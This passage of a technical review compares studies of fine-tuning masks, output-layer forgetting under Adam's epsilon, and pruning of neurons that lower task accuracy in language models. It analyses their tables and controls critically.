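The factor S depends on the training signal, in this case on how much the rewards vary. A weight with a small Fisher value can have a large average gradient only if S is large. The researchers trained either the highest-scoring weights or the same number of randomly chosen weights, and tested the model on 500 competition problems. The model solved 22.7% of the problems before training and 56.4% after they trained every weight.

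| Share of weights trained | Fisher mask | Random mask |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 49.7% | 23.2% |
| 0.1% | 51.4% | 23.9% |
| 1% | 55.0% | 31.1% |
| 5% | 56.0% | 47.6% |

With 0.1% of the weights, the Fisher mask achieved 85% of the improvement from full training, while the random mask achieved almost none. The scores also stayed useful as the weights changed, which matters for a mask chosen only once. In full training, 73% of the weights that started in the top 1% by score were still there after 1,000 steps.

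These runs also used a single learning rate, which puts random masks at a disadvantage. In *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, Xu and Zhang (2024) tuned the rate separately for each method and found that the fewer weights a random mask trains, the higher the rate it needs. On one image dataset, the best rate was 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning, 10⁻³ for a random 1% of the weights, and 10⁻¹ for a random 0.01%. With suitable rates, random masks matched full fine-tuning on language tasks. OPT-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model, averaged 75.8 across eleven datasets after full fine-tuning, 76.1 with a random 0.01% of its weights trained, and 75.2 with 0.001%.

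Xu and Zhang used small training sets and fairly simple tasks, so their result might not carry over to competition maths. However, *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that many independently drawn random masks also work for reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The Fisher masks in the table therefore probably do better at least partly because training with them is faster at a low learning rate. That is useful, but it isn't evidence that only the high-scoring weights can learn the task.

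Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Xu and Zhang measured what the models forgot. A fair comparison of forgetting would need to tune the learning rate separately for each mask and use models that fit the new task about equally well, as would a comparison of full fine-tuning with LoRA.

### Which methods the result counts against

Gradient-based methods differ both in the data they use for scoring and in what they do with the highest-scoring weights.

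| Method | Data used for scoring | Highest-scoring weights |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | Old task | Held near their old values |
| FGGM | New task | Trained |
| Gradient mask tested by Sun and colleagues | General instructions | Trained |

The random mask's advantage is consistent with EWC, which protects high-scoring weights, and may even support its reasoning. Weights with large gradients on general instructions probably affect many tasks, so training them could do more damage than training random ones. A mask that froze those weights and trained low-scoring ones would have tested this idea, but Sun and colleagues did not include one. Their result also provides little evidence about CPL, which selects weights by whether two gradients agree in sign rather than by gradient size.

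FGGM is closer to the mask that did worse, because it also trains the highest-scoring weights. FGGM scores weights on different data, but that may not matter much. When Sun and colleagues took the calibration examples from the five tasks instead of Alpaca, 42% of the selected weights changed, but backward transfer barely changed (0.495 against 0.491). They tried this with only one seed.

Other differences are harder to dismiss. FGGM makes a new mask for each task, trains 30% of the model's own weights instead of 10% of one LoRA matrix, and groups weights by row. The result therefore casts doubt on FGGM's reason for choosing the highest-scoring weights, but it doesn't show that a random mask would beat FGGM. Adding a mask of randomly chosen rows to the TRACE comparison would test that directly.

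### Task-specific and language-specific neurons

Two studies of whole neurons seem to disagree even more sharply about how much it helps to choose which neurons to train. Leng and Xiong (2024), in *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*, found that training chosen neurons worked far better than training random ones. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, found almost no difference between the two.

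Leng and Xiong scored each feed-forward neuron in Llama-2-7B on a task's own data:

score = | gradient of the loss with respect to the activation × activation |

Each neuron was ranked by a first-order estimate of how much the loss would change if its activation were zero. For each task, only the top 10% of neurons were trained, and the model was then tested on the same task.

| Average score | Untuned | Random neurons trained | Task-specific neurons trained |
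|---|---|---|---|
| Six classification tasks | 53.3 | 54.8 | 83.2 |
| Six text-generation tasks | 19.8 | 22.5 | 37.0 |

The gains in classification were 29.9 points for task-specific neurons and 1.5 for random ones. In text generation, the gains were 17.2 and 2.7 points. Bloom-7B, an older multilingual model, showed the same pattern.

Training a random tenth of Llama-2-7B's feed-forward neurons, which cont
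 roughly 400 million weights, left accuracy on MNLI at a surprisingly low 34.7%, about what guessing among its three labels would give. Xu and Zhang got good results from far smaller random masks once they had raised the learning rate. The learning rate here may have suited the gradient-chosen neurons but been too low for the random ones, which could explain much of the gap.

Mondal and colleagues chose neurons by language instead of by task. One of their methods measures how often each neuron is active on Wikipedia text in each language. If p₁, p₂ and so on are a neuron's activation rates, scaled to add up to 1, the method computes the entropy

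−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Entropy is low when a neuron is active mainly in one or two languages, and the method labels such neurons language-specific. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 100,000 English examples from XNLI, a multilingual version of MNLI, and tested it in three other languages.

| Test language | No neurons trained | Random neurons trained | Language-specific neurons trained |
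|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 80.5% | 80.1% | 80.1–80.3% |
| Hindi | 75.0% | 74.8% | 74.9% |
| Urdu | 70.0% | 69.8% | 69.8–70.0% |

The ranges cover two ways of choosing neurons and three choices of language: English, the test language, or both.

All these models, including those in the first column, also had trainable attention layers and a trainable classifier. These were enough to learn the task, so training the neurons as well could add little. The learning rate of 10⁻⁶ was also low for LoRA, so training may barely have changed the neurons. In Leng and Xiong's experiment, the neurons were the only part that could learn, so a poor choice of neurons lowered the score.

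The papers also select neurons differently. Leng and Xiong's score estimates a neuron's effect on the task, whereas Mondal and colleagues used activity on Wikipedia text, which doesn't show whether a neuron helps decide if one sentence follows from another. A neuron used mainly for Hindi also may not improve when the training examples are in English. Mondal and colleagues used ten random neurons in every layer, while the number of language-specific neurons varied widely from layer to layer, so the random control did not closely match the language-specific set. Their result shows that these language-specific neurons didn't help transfer between languages in this setting, which does not contradict Leng and Xiong's finding that neurons chosen for a task learn that task well.

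Leng and Xiong also tested forgetting by training a model on eight classification tasks in turn, updating only the current task's neurons each time. Average accuracy at the end was 70.0%, compared with 34.6% for full fine-tuning and 84.5% for a separate model per task. They attribute the improvement to keeping the tasks in separate neurons, but they did not repeat this test with randomly chosen neurons.

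Separation alone may not be the reason. Sun and colleagues gave each task its own random LoRA mask, so that tasks shared few trained weights. They ran each setup once at each of four LoRA ranks, and the separate masks led to more forgetting than one shared random mask at three of the four ranks.

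## Forgetting in the output weights of words absent from the training data

Training a model on Korean text can damage its English by changing the weights that score English words as possible next words, even though the Korean text seems not to use them. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, traced between a third and a half of the forgetting in five models to these weights, which lie outside the feed-forward neurons and attention layers. Changing one number in the optimiser prevented much of the damage, but editing the same weights after training barely helped.

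### One row of weights per token

At each position in a text, the last transformer layer produces a vector h, called the hidden state. The output layer has one row of weights for every token in the vocabulary, from 32,000 rows in TinyLlama to about 152,000 in Qwen2.5-0.5B. The score of token t is the dot product of its row with the hidden state, zₜ = h·wₜ. A function called softmax turns the scores of all V tokens into probabilities that add up to 1:

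pₜ = exp(zₜ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_V))

If the correct next token is y, the loss is

−log p_y = log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_V)) − z_y

Raising zₜ slightly increases the first term at the rate pₜ. It affects the second term only if t is the correct token. Since zₜ = h·wₜ, the chain rule multiplies the result by h:

gradient for row t = (pₜ − 1) h if t is the correct token, and pₜ h otherwise

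A token that never appears in the new data is never the correct one, so its gradient is always pₜh. A step of plain gradient descent subtracts ηpₜh from the token's row, which lowers its score for that hidden state by ηpₜ(h·h). The score can only fall, because h·h is a sum of squares. With h = (2, 1), pₜ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, for example, it falls by 0.1 × 0.01 × 5 = 0.005. In another context, with hidden state h′, the score changes by −ηpₜ(h·h′). An English word's score therefore falls in English text too if the hidden states there point in broadly the same direction as those in Korean text.

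The input embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors, don't have this problem because each row receives a gradient only when its token occurs. Five of the models that Han and colleagues studied keep input and output embeddings separate. During training on Korean, 35% to 51% of the input weights in these models never received a gradient, while every output weight did.

### How Adam enlarges tiny gradients

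Under plain gradient descent, the push on an absent token is proportional to its probability, so it is tiny for most tokens and fades as the probability falls. Adam and its variant AdamW instead move each weight by

η × m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

where m̂ and v̂ are the running averages of the weight's recent gradients and of their squares. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, suggested 10⁻⁸ as a default. They designed the step so that its size doesn't depend on the scale of the gradients. Doubling every gradient doubles both m̂ and √v̂, and the two changes cancel.

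If a weight receives the same gradient g at every step, m̂ equals g and √v̂ equals its absolute value. The step is then η times |g| / (|g| + ε). The following values are illustrative:

| Steady gradient | Ratio when ε = 0.00000001 | Ratio when ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.99999 | 0.91 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

Plain gradient descent would move the second weight a thousandth as far as the first. Adam with its default ε moves both by almost the full learning rate. Raising ε to 0.0001 barely shrinks the first weight's step but cuts the second's to about a hundredth of its previous size.

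Adam takes its largest steps where gradients are consistent, because gradients that keep changing sign largely cancel in m̂. The gradients of absent tokens are unusually consistent. Han and colleagues measured how far weights in Pythia-410M travelled in 120 training steps. Weights with √v̂ below 10⁻⁶ travelled 72% as far as those with √v̂ above 10⁻⁴. They also moved more consistently in one direction, with a net movement of 70% of the distance travelled, compared with 29% for the weights with the largest gradients.

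*Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) analyses a simplified case in which each token has a single adjustable score. Sign descent, an extreme version of Adam, moves every weight by a fixed distance at each step, so the score of a token that never occurs falls by that distance every time, however improbable the token already is.

The arithmetic for ε holds for a single step, but not for a whole training run. Kyo (2026), in *Replaying the Same Gradients at a Different ε*, trained a small transformer from scratch and followed the output row of a token that occurred only four times in the training text. When Kyo raised ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ for the whole model, the row moved 5.0 to 7.7 times as far as predicted from the original gradients. This is probably because a row that has moved less leaves its token with a higher probability, which makes later gradients larger.

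### Locating the damage by freezing weights

Gu and Feng (2020), in *Investigating Catastrophic Forgetting During Continual Training for Neural Machine Translation*, adapted translation models from news to subjects such as law and medicine. Freezing the output layer reduced forgetting of the news domain without hurting translation in the new domain. They did not identify which rows of that layer caused the forgetting.

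Han and colleagues trained eight models on 40 million tokens of Korean. They measured learning as the fall in loss on held-out Korean, and forgetting as the average rise in loss on held-out English and code. Both are in nats, the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Forgetting in Pythia-410M was 0.664 nats, which means that the geometric average of the probability it gave to the correct token fell by about half.

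To locate the forgetting, they grouped the weights by position (input embeddings, output embeddings, and the attention and feed-forward layers in between) and by the size of √v̂ in an ordinary run. They then repeated the training with one group frozen at a time. Each cell below gives the share of forgetting that freezing the group prevented, followed by the change in learning.

| Model | Output weights with smallest √v̂ | Same number of middle-layer weights | Middle-layer weights with √v̂ of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
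|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 31.4% / +5.2% | 11.2% / +7.5% | 56.3% / −40.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 33.7% / +2.0% | 0.4% / +0.2% | 43.8% / −23.8% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 37.0% / +0.1% | 2.9% / −0.4% | 57.0% / −13.5% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 31.3% / +1.6% | 4.4% / −0.4% | 25.5% / −1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 51.0% / +4.4% | 12.3% / −9.4% | 26.8% / −36.3% |

Freezing the output weights prevented much more forgetting than freezing the same number of middle-layer weights with low √v̂, and it did not reduce learning. Freezing input embeddings with small √v̂ had almost no effect. But the last column is evidence that forgetting also occurs outside the output layer. In three models, freezing the more active middle-layer weights prevented even more forgetting, though it greatly reduced learning. In OLMo, it prevented a quarter of the forgetting with almost no loss of learning. The shares of forgetting prevented can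 also overlap, since freezing one part of a network changes how the rest trains.

In Qwen, trained with 1% of general text mixed in, freezing a random 96.6% of the output embeddings as a control prevented 66.4% of the forgetting. Freezing the same share but choosing tokens that were rare or absent in the Korean data prevented 68.2%. The random mask reduced learning by 4.4%, and the chosen one by only 0.2%. With so much of the layer frozen, the choice of rows hardly affected forgetting but did affect how much the model learned.

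### Raising ε for the output layer only

The remedy is to set ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output layer and leave it at 10⁻⁸ elsewhere. This is a softer version of the update masks that other methods apply to the rest of the network, since it slows the weights with the smallest gradients rather than stopping them. The median output weight had a √v̂ of 10⁻⁸ to 8 × 10⁻⁸, depending on the model. With ε at 10⁻⁴, a steady gradient of that size would produce less than a thousandth of a full step.

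| Model | Forgetting, default ε | Forgetting, raised ε | Reduction | Change in learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.664 | 0.373 | 43.8% | +10.9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.629 | 0.202 | 67.9% | +5.4% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.361 | 0.187 | 48.1% | +0.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.473 | 0.261 | 44.8% | +2.2% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 1.137 | 0.689 | 39.4% | +1.8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.109 | 0.044 | 60.2% | +0.8% |
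| Pythia-12B | 0.101 | 0.035 | 65.3% | +1.1% |

Raising ε removed 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting in these seven settings, whose models range from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The eighth model, Pythia-160M, collapsed at the learning rate given by Han and colleagues' selection rule, and raising ε at that rate increased forgetting by 22%. At a tenth of that rate, raising ε removed 73% of the forgetting.

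The result for Pythia-410M is less reliable than it appears in the table. With six random seeds instead of three, the average reduction was 32.7%, and the model learned 7.0% less Korean. Han and colleagues also chose learning rates mainly for how much Korean the models learned. For this model, the chosen rate gave 0.6% more learning than a rate about a third as high, but caused roughly four times the forgetting. Lowering the rate would therefore have prevented more forgetting than raising ε did, with almost no loss of learning. At the lower rate, raising ε still removed about half of the forgetting, so the two remedies can be combined.

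If the mechanism is right, other ways of stopping the pushes on absent tokens should work about equally well. In Qwen, Han and colleagues prevented 70.7% of the forgetting by freezing the rows of tokens that occur fewer than 1,000 times in the new data, and 70.2% by updating a row only when its token appears in the current batch. The larger ε prevented 69.5% at the same learning rate. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2021) used a method similar to the second, weakening the push on rare tokens while training a model from scratch. This lowered the model's perplexity, the exponential of its loss, from 439 to 75 on rare tokens and barely changed it on frequent ones.

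Another possible remedy changes v̂ instead of ε. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) proposes averaging v̂ over the whole vocabulary, so a rare token's small gradients no longer have their own small divisor. In a small model that Kar trained from scratch, tokens absent from the training data ended with an average log-probability of −27.4 under Adam, −13.2 under Coupled Adam and −13.5 under plain gradient descent with momentum. Neither study tested whether Coupled Adam reduces forgetting in fine-tuning.

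LoRA usually leaves the output layer frozen. When Han and colleagues let a LoRA on Qwen change that layer too, forgetting rose from 0.121 to 2.820 nats. Raising ε for the output layer reduced forgetting to 0.252 nats, and the model learned more Korean than it did with the layer frozen.

### Repairing the rows after training

The rows of absent tokens moved largely together. In three models trained on Korean, a single direction accounted for 66% to 81% of their squared movement. Han and colleagues subtracted varying amounts of this shared movement from the trained models, but this reversed at most 0.7%, 2.5% and 4.6% of the forgetting in the three models. Subtracting all of it undid between 7.7% and 133.6% of what the models had learned, leaving the worst-affected model worse at Korean than before training.

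Fully restoring the rows of absent tokens was no better. In Qwen, again with 1% general text in the training data, a full reset increased forgetting by 12.3% after 6.7 million tokens and by 68.7% after 40 million. Yet freezing the rows from the start prevents most of the forgetting. Both procedures leave the absent tokens with their original output weights, so the difference must come from the other weights, which seem to have adjusted to the drifting rows during training. Restoring the rows then disrupts that adjustment. Slowing the drift during training avoids the problem because the other weights have much less to adjust to.

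Han and colleagues found some of this adjustment in the rows themselves. When they kept only the shared movement of the absent rows, forgetting rose to between 1.6 and 2.4 times its previous level. They could not establish whether the middle layers had also adjusted.

Repair after training is still possible if it changes the whole model. Moving every weight in Qwen 5% of the way back to its original value reversed 11.4% of the forgetting and 1.0% of the learning. Moving every weight halfway back reversed 81.0% of the forgetting and 29.9% of the learning. A larger ε gives a better trade-off, but a developer has to set it before training.

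### New data that covers most of the vocabulary

The output layer should matter less when the new data contains most of the tokens that the old tasks need. Han and colleagues tested this with Alpaca, a set of English instructions, and KoAlpaca, its Korean counterpart. Raising ε for the output layer prevented 5.6% to 14.6% of the forgetting with Alpaca and 29.8% to 43.3% with KoAlpaca. Vocabulary may not explain the whole difference, because only Pythia-410M used the same learning rate for both datasets. With Alpaca, freezing the feed-forward layers prevented 28% to 45% of the forgetting but reduced learning by 4% to 15%. Even with KoAlpaca, freezing the attention layers of Pythia-410M prevented 42.7% of the forgetting, more than the larger ε did, and barely reduced learning.

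A developer can estimate the risk before training by counting tokens. Han and colleagues calculate the share of the old test text made up of tokens occurring fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. For the Pythia models, this share was 34% when the new data was maths, 56% for code and 63% for Korean. Forgetting in Pythia-410M rose in the same order, from 0.043 to 0.080 to 0.657 nats. The jump for Korean is partly due to the higher learning rate used for it, since code caused 0.325 nats of forgetting at that rate. Across different models, the share predicted forgetting less well. Its rank correlation with forgetting was 0.60, below the threshold of 0.7 that Han and colleagues had set in advance.

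The remedy also depends on the optimiser, because plain gradient descent doesn't enlarge tiny gradients. Han and colleagues exclude Muon, a newer optimiser that doesn't rescale each weight's update separately. But Kar notes that developers who use Muon for the middle layers usually still train the output layer with AdamW, so their models could have the same problem.

Nearly all these results are for loss rather than accuracy. In one exception, Han and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B on maths with 1% general text, using either the default ε or one raised only to 10⁻⁵. Average accuracy on five general benchmarks fell by 3.21 points with the default ε and by 0.52 points with the larger one.

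## Removing neurons that lower accuracy on a task

A removal mask can delete old knowledge that hurts a new task, whereas update masks and a larger ε protect a model's old abilities during training. In *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025) used only ten example questions to choose which neurons to delete from a single layer of Llama-2-7B-chat. The model's accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, rose from 70.5% to 78.1%. The gain held on the full test set, but it may come more from correcting the model's preference for one answer than from better reading.

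### Habits that do not carry over

A model can learn a surface cue that works in its training text, such as an association between certain keywords and a particular answer option, and keep relying on it where it misleads. Ali and colleagues call this kind of reliance a domain-specific mechanism. They hypothesize that a limited set of feed-forward neurons drives these mechanisms, pushing the model towards a confident answer whether or not the answer is right. They delete the neurons that contribute most, whereas most pruning methods delete those that contribute least in order to make a model smaller.

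A neuron can contribute a lot without being harmful. In the three-neuron layer from the earlier masking example, deleting neuron 1 corrected the answer for "the Award" but made the answer for "Washington" wrong. The method therefore has to find neurons that contribute a lot and then check whether removing them improves accuracy on the task.

### Integrated gradients over a neuron's weight

Ali and colleagues measure prominence with integrated gradients. Let M be the model's highest output score on a question, before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Let ŵ be a neuron's weight. The score is

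IG = ŵ × (average of ∂M/∂w as w rises from 0 to ŵ)

The average matters because the gradient at the final weight alone can miss a neuron's effect. Suppose that ŵ = 1 and that the top score depends on the weight as M(w) = 1 + 4w − 2w². The gradient is 4 − 4w, which is zero at w = 1, so a score based only on that point would be zero even though the neuron affects the top score. As w goes from 0 to 1, the gradient falls steadily from 4 to 0 and averages 2, so the integrated-gradients score is 2. This equals M(1) − M(0) = 3 − 1, the amount by which the top score would drop if the neuron were removed. In practice, a program averages the gradient over a limited number of points. Four evenly spaced points give gradients of 3, 2, 1 and 0, for an estimate of 1.5, and twenty points give an estimate of 1.9.

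When a neuron is scaled on its own, its score equals the drop from deleting it. Measuring that drop directly would take a separate run for each of Llama-2-7B's 352,256 neurons. Ali and colleagues scored all of them in about 4.4 seconds per question. That is too fast for scaling each neuron separately, so they presumably scaled many together. Each score would then be the neuron's share of a joint effect, and only an estimate of the drop from deleting that neuron alone.

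In a real model the weight is a vector. Ali and colleagues use the incoming vector whose dot product with the input passes through the smoothed ReLU in a SwiGLU neuron. Setting this vector to zero makes the neuron's activation zero on every input, which removes the neuron.

### From scores to a mask

The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw ten questions at random from the task's training set.
2. Score every feed-forward neuron on each question and average the ten scores.
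3. For each layer in turn, delete the top-scoring 5% of its neurons, then 10%, and so on up to 40%. Measure accuracy after each deletion, restoring the neurons before trying the next setting.
4. Keep the layer and percentage with the highest accuracy.

Llama-2-7B has 32 layers with 11,008 neurons each, so the search covers 256 settings, each deleting about 550 to 4,400 neurons. The paper's pseudocode extends the range to 50%, which would make 320 settings.

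Scoring needs no labels, because M is the score of whatever answer the model prefers, but the search needs them to measure accuracy. The method uses ten labels, although Ali and colleagues describe their result on film reviews as achieved without labelled data. Ten is very few compared with the 9,430 training questions in BoolQ.

Their description of the search is also inconsistent. The method section mentions a held-out validation set, but the introduction and an appendix say the same ten questions were used for both scoring and searching. Either way, the reported accuracies come from separate test sets.

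### Results

For Llama-2-7B-chat, the table compares the original model with random pruning, the chosen mask, and full fine-tuning on the whole training set. In SST-2, the model classifies a film review as positive or negative. In NLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, and in Balanced COPA, it picks which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third.

| Task | Original | Random pruning | Chosen neurons pruned | Full fine-tuning |
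|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 70.52% | 70.51% | 78.12% | 88.75% |
| SST-2 | 88.63% | 88.65% | 93.54% | 96.70% |
| NLI | 63.11% | 63.22% | 63.78% | 90.07% |
| MMLU | 44.90% | 44.10% | 49.68% | – |
| Balanced COPA | 70.80% | 66.00% | 74.40% | – |

Pruning achieved 61% of the gain from full fine-tuning on SST-2 and 42% on BoolQ, but only 2.5% on NLI. Deleting neurons can only uncover abilities the remaining network already has, and on NLI the remaining network was apparently not much better than the original model.

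Tests in other languages only partly fit this reading. On a multilingual version of COPA, pruning raised accuracy from 61.2% to 67.4% in Italian and from 62.8% to 68.6% in Chinese. In Swahili, Tamil and Thai, the model scored between 49% and 51% both before and after pruning, about chance with two options. But pruning raised accuracy only from 51.4% to 55.4% in Indonesian and from 51.8% to 54.8% in Vietnamese. SADI, a method that adjusts activations as the model runs, reached 63.6% and 60.4% in these two languages, though it used far more labelled examples. The model therefore had some ability in both languages that pruning did not bring out.

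Three newer models also improved on all six tasks that Ali and colleagues tried. Some of the results were:

| Model | Task | Original | Random pruning | Chosen neurons pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BoolQ | 75.19% | 75.19% | 82.35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 63.54% | 63.54% | 66.78% |
| Mistral-7B | BoolQ | 86.14% | 86.14% | 87.65% |
| Mistral-7B | SST-2 | 87.95% | 87.93% | 92.43% |
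| Qwen2.5-7B | NLI | 65.66% | 65.66% | 70.45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SST-5 | 42.53% | 42.53% | 52.85% |

SST-5 uses the same kind of film reviews as SST-2, but with five labels from very negative to very positive. The 10.3-point gain on SST-5 is the largest in the study.

### What the random control rules out

Removal masks need to be compared with random masks for the same reason update masks do. When a search chooses the removal mask, the random masks should go through the same search, because with 256 attempts some settings will look good by luck. A fair control would delete random neurons at every layer and percentage, keep the setting with the best accuracy on the ten questions, and test that one. Ali and colleagues do not describe how they chose the layer or percentage for random pruning.

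The random-pruning scores suggest that the control was a much weaker intervention than the method. Across the three newer models and six tasks, 12 of the 18 scores are identical to the original model's to two decimal places, and none differs by more than 0.04 points. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, and deleting even 5% of a layer's neurons would normally change some of the answers. Gains and losses would be very unlikely to cancel so exactly in most of the tests. Either the random masks removed very few neurons, or the neurons came from layers where removal has almost no effect. On Llama-2, however, random pruning lowered accuracy on Balanced COPA by 4.8 points.

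The control shows that deleting just any neurons does not improve a model. But part of the chosen neurons' advantage could come from the search for a good layer rather than from the scores, and the published comparison cannot separate the two.

### Choosing among hundreds of settings with ten questions

With ten questions, accuracy can take only eleven values. A setting with a true accuracy of 75% has a 5.6% chance of getting all ten right, so among 256 independent settings with that accuracy, about 14 would get a perfect score. A setting with a true accuracy of 82% would get one only 13.7% of the time. Real settings are not independent, since they are versions of one model answering the same questions, but ties are still likely.

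In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) found that choosing with so few examples often leads to poor choices. They had nine models recall facts, such as where a person was born, and used five examples to choose among about a dozen wordings of each prompt. For most models, the chosen prompt beat a random one only about 56% of the time, and on average its accuracy was 5 to 7 points below the best prompt's. About a quarter of the time, choosing this way lowered accuracy by around 13 points. Perez and colleagues ranked prompts by their loss on the examples, because accuracy on five examples would have produced ties. Ali and colleagues ranked settings by accuracy, but they could have used loss instead.

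Even so, their search seems to have been more reliable than this would suggest. In one example, the unpruned Llama-2 got two of the ten SST-2 questions wrong. Pruning layer 10 fixed both, and that layer also had the lowest error on the test set, 6.46%. Ali and colleagues also repeated the whole procedure with five different draws of BoolQ questions on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Questions per draw | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
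|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82.93% | 0.65 |
| 50 | 82.57% | 0.05 |
| 100 | 82.43% | 0.02 |

Even with ten questions, the spread was much smaller than the gain of more than 7 points. One reason is that the percentage of neurons deleted hardly matters. For this model, deleting 10% to 35% of the layer gave accuracies of 80.8% to 82.3% on BoolQ and 89.9% to 92.1% on SST-2. The search therefore mainly has to find a suitable layer, and there may be several.

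The results on Llama-2 varied more with the number of questions:

| Questions used | BoolQ | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 70.52% | 88.63% |
| 5 | 76.72% | 92.76% |
| 10 | 78.12% | 93.54% |
| 20 | 76.23% | 92.88% |

More information should not make the choice worse, so the drop at 20 is probably noise. The main results use 10, and if Ali and colleagues chose that number after seeing these test scores, the reported gain on BoolQ is one or two points too high.

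Ali and colleagues also searched for a mask using ten BoolQ questions that Llama-3.1-8B already answered correctly. The resulting mask reached 85.25% accuracy, compared with 82.35% when the questions were chosen at random. This is puzzling because every mask that preserves all ten correct answers gets the same perfect score, so accuracy on these questions couldn't have identified the best mask. They do not state how they broke ties. Many different masks may improve BoolQ accuracy, in which case an almost arbitrary choice among them would work.

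Choosing masks with questions that the model got wrong worked less well. Masks chosen with ten such questions reached 79.81% accuracy on BoolQ and 87.50% on SST-2, which is below the original model's 88.87% on SST-2.

### Corrected preferences for certain answers

If many masks help, they may be correcting something simple that affects a lot of answers at once. An obvious candidate is label bias, which *Beyond Performance* (2024) defines as a tendency to give certain answers a higher probability regardless of the question. An invented example with 50 questions whose answer is "yes" and 50 whose answer is "no" shows how much accuracy it can cost:

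| Model | "Yes" questions right | "No" questions right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too ready to answer "no" | 27 | 48 | 75% |
| Same model, with a constant added to the score for "yes" | 41 | 41 | 82% |

Adding the constant changes the model's answers to questions on which "yes" and "no" were close. Most of the errors were in one direction, so most of these changes are corrections, even though the constant gives the model no new information about any passage.

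The scoring method seems well suited to finding neurons that cause such a bias. Suppose a model answers "no" on eight of the ten questions. A neuron that adds 1 to the score for "no" on every question contributes to the model's preferred answer eight times, so its average is 0.8. A neuron that responds to useful information in three of the passages, and adds 2 to the preferred answer each time, averages 0.6. The first neuron ranks higher although its output is the same whatever the question. Deleting it has the same effect as adding 1 to the score for "yes".

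In *UniBias*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024) looked for feed-forward neurons and attention heads to remove. They chose those that affect the label scores, favour some labels over others, and contribute almost the same amount whatever the input. On film reviews, Llama-2-7B answered "positive" more often than "negative", and it favoured "good" over "bad" even more strongly. When the labels were "satisfied" and "disappointed", it favoured "disappointed". These preferences matched what the neurons' value vectors added to each word's score before the model had read any review.

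Zhou and colleagues also tested three calibration methods, which adjust the output probabilities to offset such preferences without changing the network. The table below shows the change in Llama-2-7B's accuracy, in points.

| Task | Pruning by Ali and colleagues | UniBias | Best calibration method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | +4.9 | +7.3 | +6.9 |
| NLI | +0.7 | +1.1 | −0.5 |
| MMLU | +4.8 | +3.1 | +2.0 |

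Calibration alone raised SST-2 accuracy from 87.2% to 94.2%, slightly above what Ali and colleagues reached by pruning. UniBias also gained little on NLI. On SST-5, where pruning helped Qwen a lot, the best calibration method raised Llama-2's accuracy from 47.0% to 55.4%. Calibration explains the MMLU gain from pruning less well, since it raised accuracy by less than half as much. The comparison is loose because Zhou and colleagues used the base model with one example per label in the prompt, while Ali and colleagues used the chat version with no examples. Zhou and colleagues did not test BoolQ.

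Another bias can arise on multiple-choice questions, such as those in MMLU, when a model favours an option because of its letter or position. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) identifies the letters as a main cause, because removing them usually made models choose more evenly among the options, while shuffling them made little difference.

Choi, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*, pruned a model to reduce this bias. They gave the model each question with its options in different orders, and averaged the difference between its last hidden states when it was right and when it was wrong to get a bias vector. They zeroed the 32 rows of the output matrix that interacted most strongly with this vector. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 52.3%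 to 56.7%, and it spread its choices more evenly over the letters. Mistral-7B, whose choices were already fairly even, went from 67.4% to 67.2%.

Changing the prompt helped Llama-3 more than pruning did. When Choi and colleagues added an "I don't know" option and then took the highest-scoring of the other options, accuracy rose to 60.7%. Combining this method with pruning raised it to 65.3%.

The wording of the prompts may also have lowered the accuracy of the models that Ali and colleagues tested. As printed in their appendix, the NLI prompt asks whether a statement is "true, false, or unclusive". The last word is presumably a mistake for "inconclusive", and a model might rarely choose it. The three labels are equally common in this dataset, so a model that never used the third could get at most two-thirds of the answers right. All four original models scored between 59% and 67%. That may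 be a coincidence, but counting how often each model gave each answer would show whether they avoided the third label.

Ali and colleagues report no such counts, and they did not calibrate the unpruned model for comparison. Until someone does both, it is reasonable to assume that much of the gain on SST-2 and SST-5, and perhaps on BoolQ, comes from a better balance between answers. The improvement is useful either way to someone who only needs a classifier, but its cause matters for the hypothesis, because a neuron that adds the same amount to "no" on every question is a much simpler fault than a learned way of reasoning that fails on a new task.

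### Signed scores and shuffled options

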